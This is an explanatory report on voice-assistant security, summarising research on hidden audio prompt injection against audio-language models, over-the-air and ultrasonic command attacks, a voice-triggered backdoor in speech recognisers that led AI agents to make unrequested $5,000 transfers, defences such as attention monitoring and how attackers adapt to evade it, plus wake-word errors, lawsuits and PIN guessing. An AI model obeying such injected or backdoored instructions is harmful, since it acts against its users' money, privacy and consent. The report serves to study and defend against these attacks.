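A single clip has to work whatever the user asks, so Chen and colleagues prepared each 15-second clip using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 different ones. They also adjusted the sound to draw more of the model's attention, a technical term for how strongly each part of the input influences the next word of the output. In a test on one model, clips prepared for a single request succeeded 18% to 65% of the time with other requests, while clips prepared with many requests succeeded more than 77%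 of the time.

The researchers tested 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and tried to produce six kinds of behaviour:

- stating that the model cannot hear the audio
- refusing the user's request
- giving false information
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a different persona
- using tools without permission.

Average success rates ranged from 96% for an unwanted web search to 79% for a two-step task in which the model listed the user's calendar events and emailed them to the attacker. Both figures come from tests on the three models able to use tools. For the other five behaviours, averages across all 13 models were between 84% and 94%.

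Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time. The model represents sound with only 1,000 distinct codes, which Chen and colleagues think left them too little room for fine adjustments. Mistral's Voxtral-Mini carried out the calendar task in only 59% of attempts because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

#### Commercial systems

AudioHijack needs the model's weights and design, so the researchers could not attack closed models directly. Instead, they prepared clips on open models and sent them to three commercial services, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. On the Microsoft service and the smaller Mistral one, which are closely related to the open models, average success ranged from 52% to 98% depending on the behaviour. The larger Mistral model shares its audio component with the open version but uses a different language model, and success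 there was lower, at 14% to 65%. Unauthorized tool use worked in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials on the three services.

These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, since Chen and colleagues sent only clips that had already worked on their own copies. They also sent the audio as files, so the results do not show whether the clips would work through a speaker and microphone. Lead author Meng Chen told IEEE Spectrum that malicious audio had been injected into a live voice chat in later, unpublished work, according to *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's repost of the magazine's article. In the same article, computer scientist Eugene Bagdasarian says that compression and other processing could weaken such signals in practice, but he considers attacks of this general kind an essentially unsolved problem.

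#### Whether people would notice

Chen and colleagues evaluated their clips with computed measures of similarity, and they published samples for readers to judge. They did not run a listening test with people, though news coverage described the clips as undetectable by human ears.

The changes were disguised as reverberation, the faint echo that a room adds to sound. The altered clips were compared with copies of the originals that had natural reverberation added, and differed from them by less than one 700th of the signal's power. On a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, speech clips scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for the better of two older methods. These scores suggest that a clip would pass for a recording made in an echoing room, but they don't show whether someone who knew the original would notice the echo.

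#### Defences

Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried had little effect:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning the model, with examples of injected instructions | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six behaviours |
| Asking the model whether its answer matched the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless audio |
| Masking part of the audio and measuring how much the output changed | Error rates of 21% to 36%, for missed attacks and false alarms alike |
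| Distorting the audio and comparing the outputs | Little better than chance |
| Monitoring the model's attention | Caught 93% of attacks, or 69% when the attacker adapted |

Asking the model to check its own answer almost never caught the attack when the answer was a refusal to help or a false claim that it could not hear the audio, because such answers look ordinary. Monitoring the model's attention worked best because the attack depends on drawing attention to the altered sound. An attacker who knew about the monitoring could make the sound draw less attention, which made the clips harder to detect and lowered their success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

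Mistral had not replied to IEEE Spectrum by the time of publication. Microsoft told the magazine that it appreciated the work. It said the study had tested controlled, direct interactions with the model, whereas developers build models into applications and can add further protection using Microsoft's tools and guidance. That description of the study is fair, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of tests on integrated products and devices as a limitation. But Microsoft's position leaves much of the protection to developers, and two of the easiest measures for them to add, a warning in the prompt and a check of the answer, were largely ineffective in these tests.

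### Results that held through the air

A speaker, a room and a microphone all alter sound, and this can destroy a carefully calculated change. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, tested whether an attack could survive these alterations. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose weights they could use. They created short bursts of background noise, with a fixed limit on amplitude, instead of altering music or speech.

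The researchers aimed for three outputs: the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" alone, with an order to delete calendar events, and with an order to send money. When they fed the noise to the model as a file, the model produced the exact target text every time, whether the noise lasted two or four seconds, and at both amplitude limits they tried.

The researchers then played noise from a laptop speaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise prepared in the original way never worked. Success rose to 70% when they prepared the noise to withstand shifts in timing and the loss of some frequencies, and to 100% (ten matching outputs out of ten) when they also allowed for background noise. They mention only the wake phrase in follow-up tests with the recorded sound, so the evidence that longer commands work when played aloud is less clear.

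A second attack also worked through the air. It was designed to make the model mistranscribe a person's speech, without substituting any particular words. The attack's noise, played from a laptop, disrupted transcription much more than random noise of similar strength.

These experiments tested a model rather than a complete assistant. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a wake-up as successful when the model wrote "Hey Qwen", but most assistants use a separate detector for the wake word, which the researchers did not test. The model also had no calendar or bank account to act on, and the researchers acknowledge that a real product might ask for a password before sending money.

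When the model was told to ignore background noise, the wake phrase still appeared every time. Simple processing of the recorded sound was more effective. Changing its sampling rate by 20% stopped the attack, as did noise reduction at full strength, though weaker settings had no effect. Compressing the audio with a neural network stopped the recorded version of the attack at every setting. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these defenses could design the noise to withstand them, just as the researchers had designed it to work when played through the air.

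### Changing what the user's own words are heard as

When an attacker plays a command to an assistant that nobody is using, an unexpected reply or light may alert the user. Li and colleagues avoided this with VRIFLE, a system that interferes while the user is giving a command and changes how the speech recognizer interprets the user's words. The user expects the assistant to respond, so its lights and sounds don't reveal the attack.

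VRIFLE combines the two kinds of covert command. Like the hidden-audio attacks, it uses an adversarial change, but it delivers that change by ultrasound, relying on the microphone nonlinearity described earlier. Because people cannot hear the ultrasound, Li and colleagues could drop the formula's penalty on the size of the change and use much stronger changes.

An ordinary ultrasonic command becomes almost unrecognizable when someone speaks over it. In tests, a recognizer got 10.8% of the characters wrong when the command was sent by itself and 96% wrong when speech overlapped with it. VRIFLE instead uses a signal designed to work with almost any speech. One part turns the start of the user's sentence into the attacker's command, and another makes the recognizer ignore whatever follows, including any attempt to correct the mistake.

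A single signal altered 18,956 utterances that the researchers had not used in preparing it, and a signal of another kind silenced 27,531. The attack worked from up to 10 metres away. It required knowledge of the recognition model, access to a recording device of the same type as the victim's, and a clear path to the target. Li and colleagues also describe recording the user's real command and replaying it by ultrasound afterwards, so that the user gets what they asked for and has less reason to suspect anything.

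In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London remove the need for any signal at the time of the attack. They assume that the attacker can tamper with a speech model before anyone uses it, for example as an insider at a supplier. The attacker trains the model further to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a certain trigger is present, in this case one person's natural voice. The model transcribes other people more or less normally but alters the transcript when that person speaks.

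The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough. In the simplest test, the model was supposed to replace everything she said with a fixed phrase. A version of OpenAI's Whisper did this on 90.2% of new recordings, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did it on 97.0%. For four other actors, Whisper's success rate was between 50% and 68%. False alarms were generally rare but reached 10.9% among the voices most similar to one of the targets.

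Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or removing a negation, such as changing "didn't" to "did". This succeeded in only 35% of suitable clips and made transcription noticeably worse for everyone. It is still the most troubling version for consent, because the assistant could receive a spoken refusal as agreement, in a transcript that otherwise matches what the user said.

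In a third test, Whisper followed the target's words with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. This happened in 93.2% of her clips. The researchers then gave samples of these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated banking system. Anthropic's Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9% of cases, OpenAI's older GPT-4o in 57.3%, Claude Sonnet in 70.8% and Claude Opus in 82.3%. The agents had little reason to object, since the instruction arrived as part of the user's own message. Anyone who read the transcript would see the added sentence but could not tell that the speaker's voice had triggered it.

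Further training on clean speech largely removed the backdoor from Whisper. For two of the targets, the attack's success rate fell from 55% and 66% to 2.3% or less, even when the new recordings did not include the target's voice. A company that adapted Whisper to its own product might remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model. Training on one set of clean recordings reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%, although recordings that included the target's voice removed the backdoor completely.

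## What a wake word does and does not show

Someone who wants to control an idle smart speaker usually has to supply the wake word as well as the command. The wake word is used to separate speech meant for the assistant from everything else the microphone picks up. A detection shows only that a program gave a stretch of sound a high enough score, which does not prove that a person addressed the device.

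### How the detector decides

A smart speaker continuously checks for its wake word with a small speech model stored on the device. Checking locally keeps household conversation off the company's servers until the device detects the word, but the model has to be small enough for a cheap processor. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. Its model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half of the processor's time.

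The Echo's detector gave each sound a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a sound scored above 0.57, the Echo turned on its light and began sending audio to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 was a "near miss", and the Echo sent nothing. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call.

The lower threshold presumably helps owners make themselves heard over music, but it also makes the assistant respond to more sounds that only resemble the wake word. Every threshold trades missed wake words against false activations, so engineers often hold the rate of one error fixed and measure the other. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors by how many wake words they miss when set to 0.1 false activations an hour. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows up to 0.5 an hour and chooses the threshold that misses the fewest wake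 words within that limit.

Even a limit of 0.5 false alarms an hour is demanding. The detector in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* scores a 1.5-second stretch of sound ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so the limit allows one false alarm for every 72,000 scores.

The trade-off between missed wake words and false activations holds for a given detector and sound quality, and improving either can reduce both errors. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* reports laboratory tests in which a detector had to find wake words in noise 10 decibels stronger than the speech. It missed 26.7% of them in a microphone's unprocessed signal and 0.1% after noise cancellation. With noise 25 decibels stronger than the speech, it missed 67.1% even after noise cancellation.

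### The second check on the server

After a device detects its wake word, a larger model on the company's servers can check the audio again. Amazon introduced this check in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used it too. The device's own detector can then have a fairly low threshold, so that it misses fewer wake words, while the server rejects some of the resulting false activations.

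If the server did not detect the wake word, it signaled the Echo to stop sending audio, and the assistant did not answer any question that followed. This took one or two seconds, and by then the Echo had already sent at least that much audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. The second check prevents unwanted actions better than unwanted recording. When the server also wrongly detected a wake word, the Echo could easily send ten seconds of audio or more.

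### How often speakers wake by mistake

Two teams measured false activations on commercial speakers by playing television to them. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used 134 hours from 12 series, with about a million words of dialogue. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain to speakers using Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and, in the United States only, Microsoft's Cortana. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the researchers searched the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

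In the American tests, the Cortana speaker had 54 distinct false activations across the two rounds, the most of the speakers tested. A second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. Most of these activations happened in fewer than a quarter of repeated playings, so a household could not easily work out which words to avoid. On the HomePod, one in ten false activations lasted 10 seconds or more.

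Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, each about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news and recorded speech, each twice, and used light sensors to detect when a device woke up. They then replayed each passage suspected of waking a device ten times, and two reviewers discarded any that contained the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

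The television samples came from five American series and totaled 120 hours. The table shows the confirmed false activations on the speakers set to English.

| Wake word | False activations in 120 hours of television | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 31 | 0.26 |
| Computer | 31 | 0.26 |
| Echo | 18 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 38 | 0.32 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 3 | 0.03 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 0.02 |
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 94 | 0.78 |

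#### From an hourly rate to a household

To estimate how many false activations a household would have in a month, multiply the hourly rate by the hours of speech the device is exposed to each day, then by 30. For a speaker set to "Alexa" near a television that is on for four hours a day, this gives

0.26 × 4 × 30 ≈ 31 false activations a month.

The other counts in the table are also monthly estimates for this household, since four hours a day for 30 days is 120 hours. They are probably somewhat high, because the researchers combined two playings of each sample and some sounds woke the speaker in only one. For "Alexa", a single playing would have produced on average between 16 and 31 of the activations in the table. Roughly half of the false activations in the whole study also got past the server. At that rate, about 8 to 16 "Alexa" activations a month would do so.

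News coverage often used higher figures. Dubois and colleagues reported up to 0.95 false activations an hour, which would mean 114 a month in the same household. But that was the highest rate for any pairing of a speaker and a series, the Echo Dot set to "Echo" during *Riverdale*. CBS News reported a range of 1.5 to 19 a day from the team's preliminary results, which the team later replaced after improving its analysis.

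The two studies had very different results for Apple's HomePod, which was among the worst devices in one and the best English-language device in the other. This may be partly because Schönherr's team counted only activations they could reproduce, and Siri's were less reproducible than Amazon's or Google's. Software versions and room acoustics may also have contributed.

These counts are more than six years old, and newer papers mostly evaluate proposed detectors, but *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) uses data from a commercial assistant. Human reviewers labelled 3,667 of the assistant's activations and judged 1,309, or 36%, to be unintentional. This suggests that developers still have many mistakes to study, but it does not show that over a third of activations in ordinary homes are accidental, because it is unclear how the 3,667 were chosen.

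### What a detection proves

Suppose people in the household above address Alexa ten times a day, or 300 times a month. With 31 false activations that month, about 91% of activations are intentional. If they address it only once a day, the figure falls to about 49%. With the same detector, an activation is therefore much weaker evidence of intent in a home where the television is on all evening and people rarely use the assistant.

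A false activation also does much less harm than a false command. Most television dialogue contains no instruction that an assistant can carry out, so a mistaken activation usually ends in silence or a reply that the assistant did not understand. For an accident to open a door, the device must wake by mistake and then interpret what follows as a request to open it. An attacker deliberately supplies both the wake word and the command, so the rate of accidental activations is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed.

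#### Sounds that resemble the wake word

Assistants sometimes mistake similar-sounding phrases for their wake words. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, "a lesson" woke Alexa, "a city" woke Siri and "OK, cool" woke Google Assistant. Earlier researchers had got Google's assistant to accept "cocaine noodles" as "OK Google". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa, although six hours of recorded noise without speech or music woke none of the speakers.

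The researchers tried to predict the mistakes by measuring how far a word is from the wake word:

distance = (sS + dD + iI) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of speech sounds that must be substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one word into the other, and N is the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i reflect how much each kind of difference matters. An improved version also considered which sounds were involved, since replacing a vowel with another vowel changes a word less than replacing it with a consonant.

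The weights that best matched the speakers' behaviour were 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and 0.24 for an insertion. Extra sounds therefore did little to prevent a match, which helps explain why "all acts of" could wake Alexa. In a separate test, the team ranked 50,000 English words by distance from each wake word. Of the 100 closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker when synthetic voices read them aloud, as did 24 of the 100 closest to "Alexa".

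Someone could use such a method to choose a harmless-sounding phrase that wakes a device. Dubois and colleagues warned that an advertisement or online video might wake devices this way without arousing suspicion. But they could not explain many of the activations. Some came from unclear or accented speech, singing or Spanish dialogue, and the researchers could not reproduce these by reading the subtitles aloud.

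#### Television and advertisements

A device can also wake when the detector has made no mistake. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a US television advertisement in which an actor said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers near viewers' televisions began reading out the burger's Wikipedia entry. Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement within hours, but Burger King then released new versions that triggered the speakers again.

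An episode of *South Park* had a similar effect later that year. According to Kaspersky's *Voice assistants hear things we don't*, the characters told Alexa to add items to a shopping cart and set an alarm for 7 a.m., and viewers' Echo speakers did so.

In both cases the wake word was present in the sound, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. False-activation studies leave such cases out. Schönherr and colleagues set aside 62 instances of "Amazon" in the news broadcasts they played because someone had said the word. Thirteen referred to fires in the Amazon rainforest and 49 to the company. None of the speakers was talking to an Echo, so a count of mistaken detections understates how often a device wakes when nobody has addressed it.

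Amazon tries to stop known broadcasts from activating its devices by using acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings. The first-generation Echo stored 50, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon's products, and received about 40 new ones a week. Amazon's servers checked audio against a larger collection. If someone says the wake word on live television, Amazon can detect the sudden peak in matching activations and tell all the affected devices to stop.

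Amazon's audio matching is a sensible defence against broadcasts, but it works only if Amazon already has the recording or many devices pick up the same sound at once. A command played in one home would probably meet neither condition. The researchers also saw the Echo wrongly report matches with advertisements that were not in its stored list.

Ultrasonic and laser commands pass the wake word check the same way a broadcast does, because the attacker includes the real word in the signal. The detector correctly finds the word in the microphone's output, although nobody in the room has said it.

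#### Alexa versus Alexa

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, found that an Echo would accept the wake word and carry out commands in audio it was playing itself. A nearby attacker could play the audio through the Echo over Bluetooth. A more distant attacker could use an Alexa add-on that played an internet radio station, but would have to trick the user into opening the add-on.

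The attacker could then control lights and locks, make calls, buy things on Amazon and change calendars. The researchers also found that the Echo failed to lower its own volume after the wake word when the sound came over Bluetooth, a flaw that doubled the recognition rate on average. By exploiting the weaknesses they found, they could make the Echo correctly carry out 99% of the commands it played to itself.

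Another flaw let a malicious add-on stay open for more than an hour instead of the usual eight seconds. If the user said the wake word and made an ordinary request during that time, the request would go to the add-on, which could answer as if it were Alexa and ask for a PIN. In this case the user has addressed the assistant, but the wake word does not show that the assistant received the request.

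Most of these commands were ordinary synthetic speech that anyone in the room could hear. The researchers also tried hidden-audio commands but found them too unreliable for a real attack. Even so, the attack kept working and went unnoticed in most of their tests in three volunteers' homes. They also surveyed 18 Echo users and found that hardly any took the steps that would have limited the attack.

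Amazon rated the reported weaknesses as medium severity. It later said it had fixed the problem with add-ons that stayed open through long silences.

The attack is a particularly clear counterexample because the Echo already has the audio it is about to play. In principle, it could compare that audio with the microphone signal and ignore any wake word that appears in both. But the Echo that Schönherr's team examined had a lower threshold while playing music, which made it easier to wake.

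### Listening without a new wake word

Saying the wake word before every sentence is tiresome, so companies let people skip it in some situations. Google's Continued Conversation setting lets them skip it just after the assistant answers, and Amazon has offered a similar follow-up mode. Alexa add-ons also wait for a reply after asking a question, which is the source of the eight-second limit in the Echo study.

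During such a pause, the wake word shows at most that someone addressed the assistant a moment ago. The next voice might belong to the same person, another member of the household or a newsreader. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather and then suggests to a friend that they order a pizza has not necessarily asked Alexa to order one.

The assistant therefore needs another way to tell whether someone is addressing it. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes software that tries to identify speech directed at a device. When the software used sound alone, 89% of the speech it accepted was meant for the device, and it accepted 83% of all speech meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 97% and 93%. The false-trigger rate was 2.1% under ordinary conditions but 7.8% with a television on.

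The trade-off between missed calls and false activations also applies here. The sound-only version of *Selective Attention System (SAS)* misclassified 3.8% of speech between people as speech to the device, and 15.9% of speech to the device as speech between people. A developer who wanted to miss fewer requests would probably have to accept more false activations.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* describes a check that runs after the assistant has transcribed the speech, so it can use the words as well as the detector's score. If the check classifies an activation as unintentional, the assistant silently drops the request. The check typically adds less than 60 milliseconds of delay. It might catch a fragment of television dialogue, but a clear, plausible command from an attacker would presumably be much harder to distinguish from a real request.

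### Lawsuits over recordings

False activations have led to two large class actions in the United States, one against Apple and one against Google. Both concern what the companies recorded after devices woke by mistake, not purchases or other actions that nobody requested.

The Apple case began in 2019, after the *Guardian* published a whistleblower's account of reviewing Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. The whistleblower alleged that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive conversations. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accused Apple of breaking wiretap laws by intercepting private conversations. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million.

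In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to the settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), under which none of the money can go back to Apple. The settlement covers people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device and whose private communications Apple obtained or shared after an "unintended Siri activation" between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024.

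Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings collected before October 2019. Payments began in early 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone users begin to receive payouts from $95 million Siri privacy settlement*.

The Google case also dates from 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google sent some recordings to outside contractors. They also alleged that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could activate the devices. Google denied the allegations and agreed to pay $68 million. The court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* states that the judge had not decided whether Google did anything wrong.

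The court approved the settlement on 13 October 2026. Buyers of Google's own devices can expect about $18 to $56 each, according to National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!*. People in a separate privacy group, whose communications Google recorded by mistake or disclosed to outside reviewers, can expect about $2 to $10. About 1.49 million people had filed claims by the end of September. Payments could not begin until the court entered a formal judgment. It had not done so by 19 October, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026).

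The privacy group had a weaker position in court because the judge in the earlier litigation had allowed device buyers to sue as a class but refused to let people do so over false activations. The group would have had to overturn that refusal on appeal before it could win anything at trial. It includes the person whose account is linked to the device and members of a user's household, but not visitors, whom a speaker can record just as easily.

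The Google settlement defines a "False Accept" as a recording made because the device detected a wake word that nobody had spoken. Under that definition, a recording set off by the Burger King advertisement would not qualify, because the actor said "OK Google". The Apple settlement's phrase, "unintended Siri activation", seems broad enough to include a wake word spoken on television.

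## Voice recognition and spoken PINs

A detector that checks only for a wake word will respond to a burglar just as it does to the owner. To limit whose commands it accepts, an assistant can compare the speaker's voice with those of enrolled users or ask for a spoken PIN.

Companies use voice match for personalization, such as choosing whose calendar to read out, and for authentication, where the assistant refuses an action unless the right person asks for it. Mistakes in authentication are more serious, because they may let a stranger into the house rather than play someone the wrong music. Sugawara and colleagues found that smart speakers mostly used voice match for personalization, while phones and tablets also used it for authentication.

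### How voice match decides

During setup, the user says a few set phrases, and software turns the recordings into a voice model, a list of numbers describing how that person sounds. When someone speaks later, the software describes the new sample in the same way and calculates how similar the two lists are. A common measure is

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Here u is the list of numbers for the enrolled voice and v is the list for the new sample. To get u · v, the software multiplies each number in u by the matching number in v and adds up the results. It then divides by the vector lengths, ‖u‖ and ‖v‖, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. The assistant accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold. Phone makers' systems are proprietary and may calculate the score differently.

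Setting the threshold involves the same kind of trade-off as wake word detection, because a strict check can reject the owner when they have a cold, whisper or are in a noisy room.

A wake phrase also gives the software very little speech to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that English has roughly 44 distinct speech sounds and "Hey Siri" contains six. If each sound gave an independent estimate of the speaker's voice, a sentence with 60 sounds would reduce the random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Speech sounds are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a longer sample would still help.

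### Synthetic voices that passed

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on an iPhone 4S with one synthetic voice, then played it "Hey Siri" in 89 others. None imitated the enrolled voice, but 35 (39%) activated the phone. The success rate varied by voice supplier, from 1 of 13 voices to 7 of 12. A random selection of five of the 89 voices would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one that worked.

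The enrolled voice was itself synthetic, and synthetic voices of that period may have resembled one another more than human voices do. Sugawara and colleagues later trained two Apple and two Android devices on a woman's real voice. They tried the 18 English voices from an online text-to-speech service and, for each device, found one that passed.

The same tests confirmed that the phones still checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. A device trained on a woman's voice carried out a command when a female voice said the wake word and a male voice said the rest. An attacker therefore needed only a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" or "OK Google", which the owner says with almost every command. Xia and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no device that checked the speaker's voice on the command itself.

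Smart speakers had voice recognition turned off by default. Sugawara and colleagues found that Alexa and Google Home blocked purchases requested by unfamiliar voices but accepted security-critical commands from them, such as unlocking a door. The researchers suggest that the speakers blocked purchases because they could not tell whose account to charge. Unlocking a door involves no charge, so the door's security depended on whether the lock required a PIN.

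### Guessing a PIN

Google's assistant left the checking of PINs to the companies that made the connected devices. Sugawara and colleagues examined one popular lock, the August Smart Lock Pro. It accepted PINs of one to six digits, allowed unlimited wrong attempts and imposed no delay between them. The researchers wrote a program that spoke one code after another in a synthetic voice, taking about 13 seconds for each. Trying every four-digit code would take

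10,000 × 13 seconds = 130,000 seconds ≈ 36 hours.

That is the maximum, and the average is about 18 hours if every code is equally likely. The program opened the door when it reached the correct code, with both three-digit and four-digit PINs. The table gives the same calculation for the other PIN lengths the lock accepted, along with the chance of guessing a random PIN in three attempts.

| Digits | Possible codes | Longest time with unlimited attempts | Chance of success in three attempts |
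|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | About 2 minutes | 30% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.6 hours | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 36 hours | 0.03% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 150 days | 0.0003% |

A three-attempt limit, which Alexa already had, defeats this attack on a four-digit PIN, however patient the attacker is. The attacker's chances are probably somewhat higher than they would be against a random PIN, since many people choose birthdays or simple patterns.

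The lock maker Schlage (2023) explains that Alexa turns off voice unlocking after three wrong PINs, until the owner logs in and re-enables it. Anyone close enough for the speaker to pick up their voice could therefore disable the feature by saying three wrong PINs, although the door would stay locked.

Ford's cars, like the August lock, did not limit wrong guesses of the PIN that protected remote unlocking and engine starting. The researchers unlocked a car and started its engine by voice, though the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park". An unofficial add-on for Tesla cars unlocked the doors without a PIN.

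A limit on guesses doesn't help if the attacker already knows the PIN. Users have to say their PIN aloud, where anyone nearby can hear it, and often reuse it for several commands or products. Sugawara and colleagues point out that requiring a PIN for more commands gives an eavesdropper more chances to learn it.

### What Apple, Google and Amazon check now

All three companies still use voice match mainly to personalize. For the front door, they rely on something else.

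Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* explains that the speaker can recognize up to six people. Each can have personal music and, with another setting turned on, send messages, make calls and check a calendar by voice. For some requests, the HomePod sends a notification to the user's iPhone for authentication. If Siri does not recognize someone, that person can say "This is" and a name, which is reasonable for correcting a playlist but would be poor security for a door. Apple requires an unlocked device to open a door. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), a HomePod owner complained on Apple's forum that the same kind of rule defeated the purpose of opening a garage by voice.

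Google compares each speaker's voice with a stored voice model, according to its help page *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*. If there is no match, the assistant treats the speaker as a guest and withholds personal results. An older version of the page warned that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view the owner's calendar. The current version omits the warning and does not specify whether the comparison covers the whole request or only the wake word.

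Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires device makers to ask for a PIN before sensitive actions, including unlocking a lock, opening a door or garage, disarming an alarm and switching a camera on or off. This closes a gap that Sugawara and colleagues found, where a lock asked for a PIN but a garage door opener often did not. However, the rules only say that a device maker "can" return an error after too many failed attempts, so whether someone could still try all 10,000 codes may depend on the lock's manufacturer.

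The lock maker Wyze states that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock its lock with the PIN, so the PIN is the check that matters. According to the documentation of riddix, a hobby project, Google blocks voice unlocking for locks connected through Matter, a common standard for smart home devices. This is weak evidence, but it might help explain why lock makers disagree about whether Google's assistant can unlock doors.

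Amazon still leaves voice unlocking off by default. Its rules for cars are stricter than Google's general ones. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a PIN reset after three wrong PINs in a row, and the old PIN must then stop working.

Amazon lets owners restrict shopping to selected people whose voices Alexa recognizes, but the restriction does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and films, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Owners can also set a four-digit code. Both controls are optional, and the default lets anyone order on the owner's account, according to Android Police's *How to use Alexa voice shopping*. Sugawara and colleagues found that Alexa blocked unfamiliar voices from buying, possibly because the researchers had turned on voice recognition for that test.

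When Amazon introduced voice recognition in 2017, shoppers with an enrolled voice no longer had to speak their confirmation code, as HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Gains Voice Identification To Recognize Who's Talking* reported. This saved time, but it replaced a secret code with the owner's voice, which other people hear in every conversation.

### Voice cloning

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to synthesize a particular user's "Hey Siri" from recordings of other speech, because nobody outside Apple knew which features of a voice Siri compared. Instead, they tried many ready-made voices or spliced together sounds from the user's recorded words.

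Voice-cloning software now uses an encoder to reduce a short recording to a description of the speaker's voice, and a decoder to produce new sentences in that voice from the description. *De-AntiFake* (2025) explains that such systems can imitate people whose voices were not in their training data, and that commercial services and free models let people without specialized expertise do this.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which commercial tools needed only a few seconds of audio to make voice copies that often fooled people. It also cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an "85% voice match". Whether a phone would accept such a copy depends on how it scores the match and what score it requires, so the 85% figure is not an acceptance rate.

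*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes synthetic speech that bypassed automatic voice checks, and criminals who imitated trusted people over the phone to get large payments authorized. These cases involve voice checks in general and human listeners, so they do not show how often a cloned voice gets past Siri, Alexa or Gemini today. But the earlier tests needed no cloning, so it would be unwise to assume that a good copy would fail.

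Cloning also makes the threshold less useful. Raising it keeps out people who happen to sound like the owner, but a good clone scores about as high as the owner, so a threshold strict enough to stop it would also reject many of the owner's requests.

### From the owner's voice to the owner's wish

Even a perfect voice match would establish only whose voice the assistant received. Suppose a visitor records the owner saying "unlock the front door" on Monday and plays it back on Tuesday. A check that only compares voices should accept the recording, even though the owner wanted the door unlocked on Monday, not Tuesday. With a cloned voice, the owner may never have given the command at all.

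Voice recognition will also reject a guest the owner wants to let in, such as a friend who comes to water the plants, because the friend's voice will not match. A PIN handles this better because the owner can share it, but the friend can also pass it on, and it will work until the owner changes it. For longer stays, Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* advises households to enroll guests and children who need particular controls, within a limit of six people.

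Voice recognition can help an assistant refuse children's requests. Google always filters Gemini's answers on sensitive topics for children with an enrolled voice, and does so by default for guests. This depends on the assistant telling family members apart. According to an older Apple page quoted by GearBrain, Siri "might have trouble telling the difference between children or people with similar voices." A child mistaken for a parent may get the parent's permissions, and a child who has overheard the PIN can use it without sounding like a parent.

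### Voice match as one barrier among several

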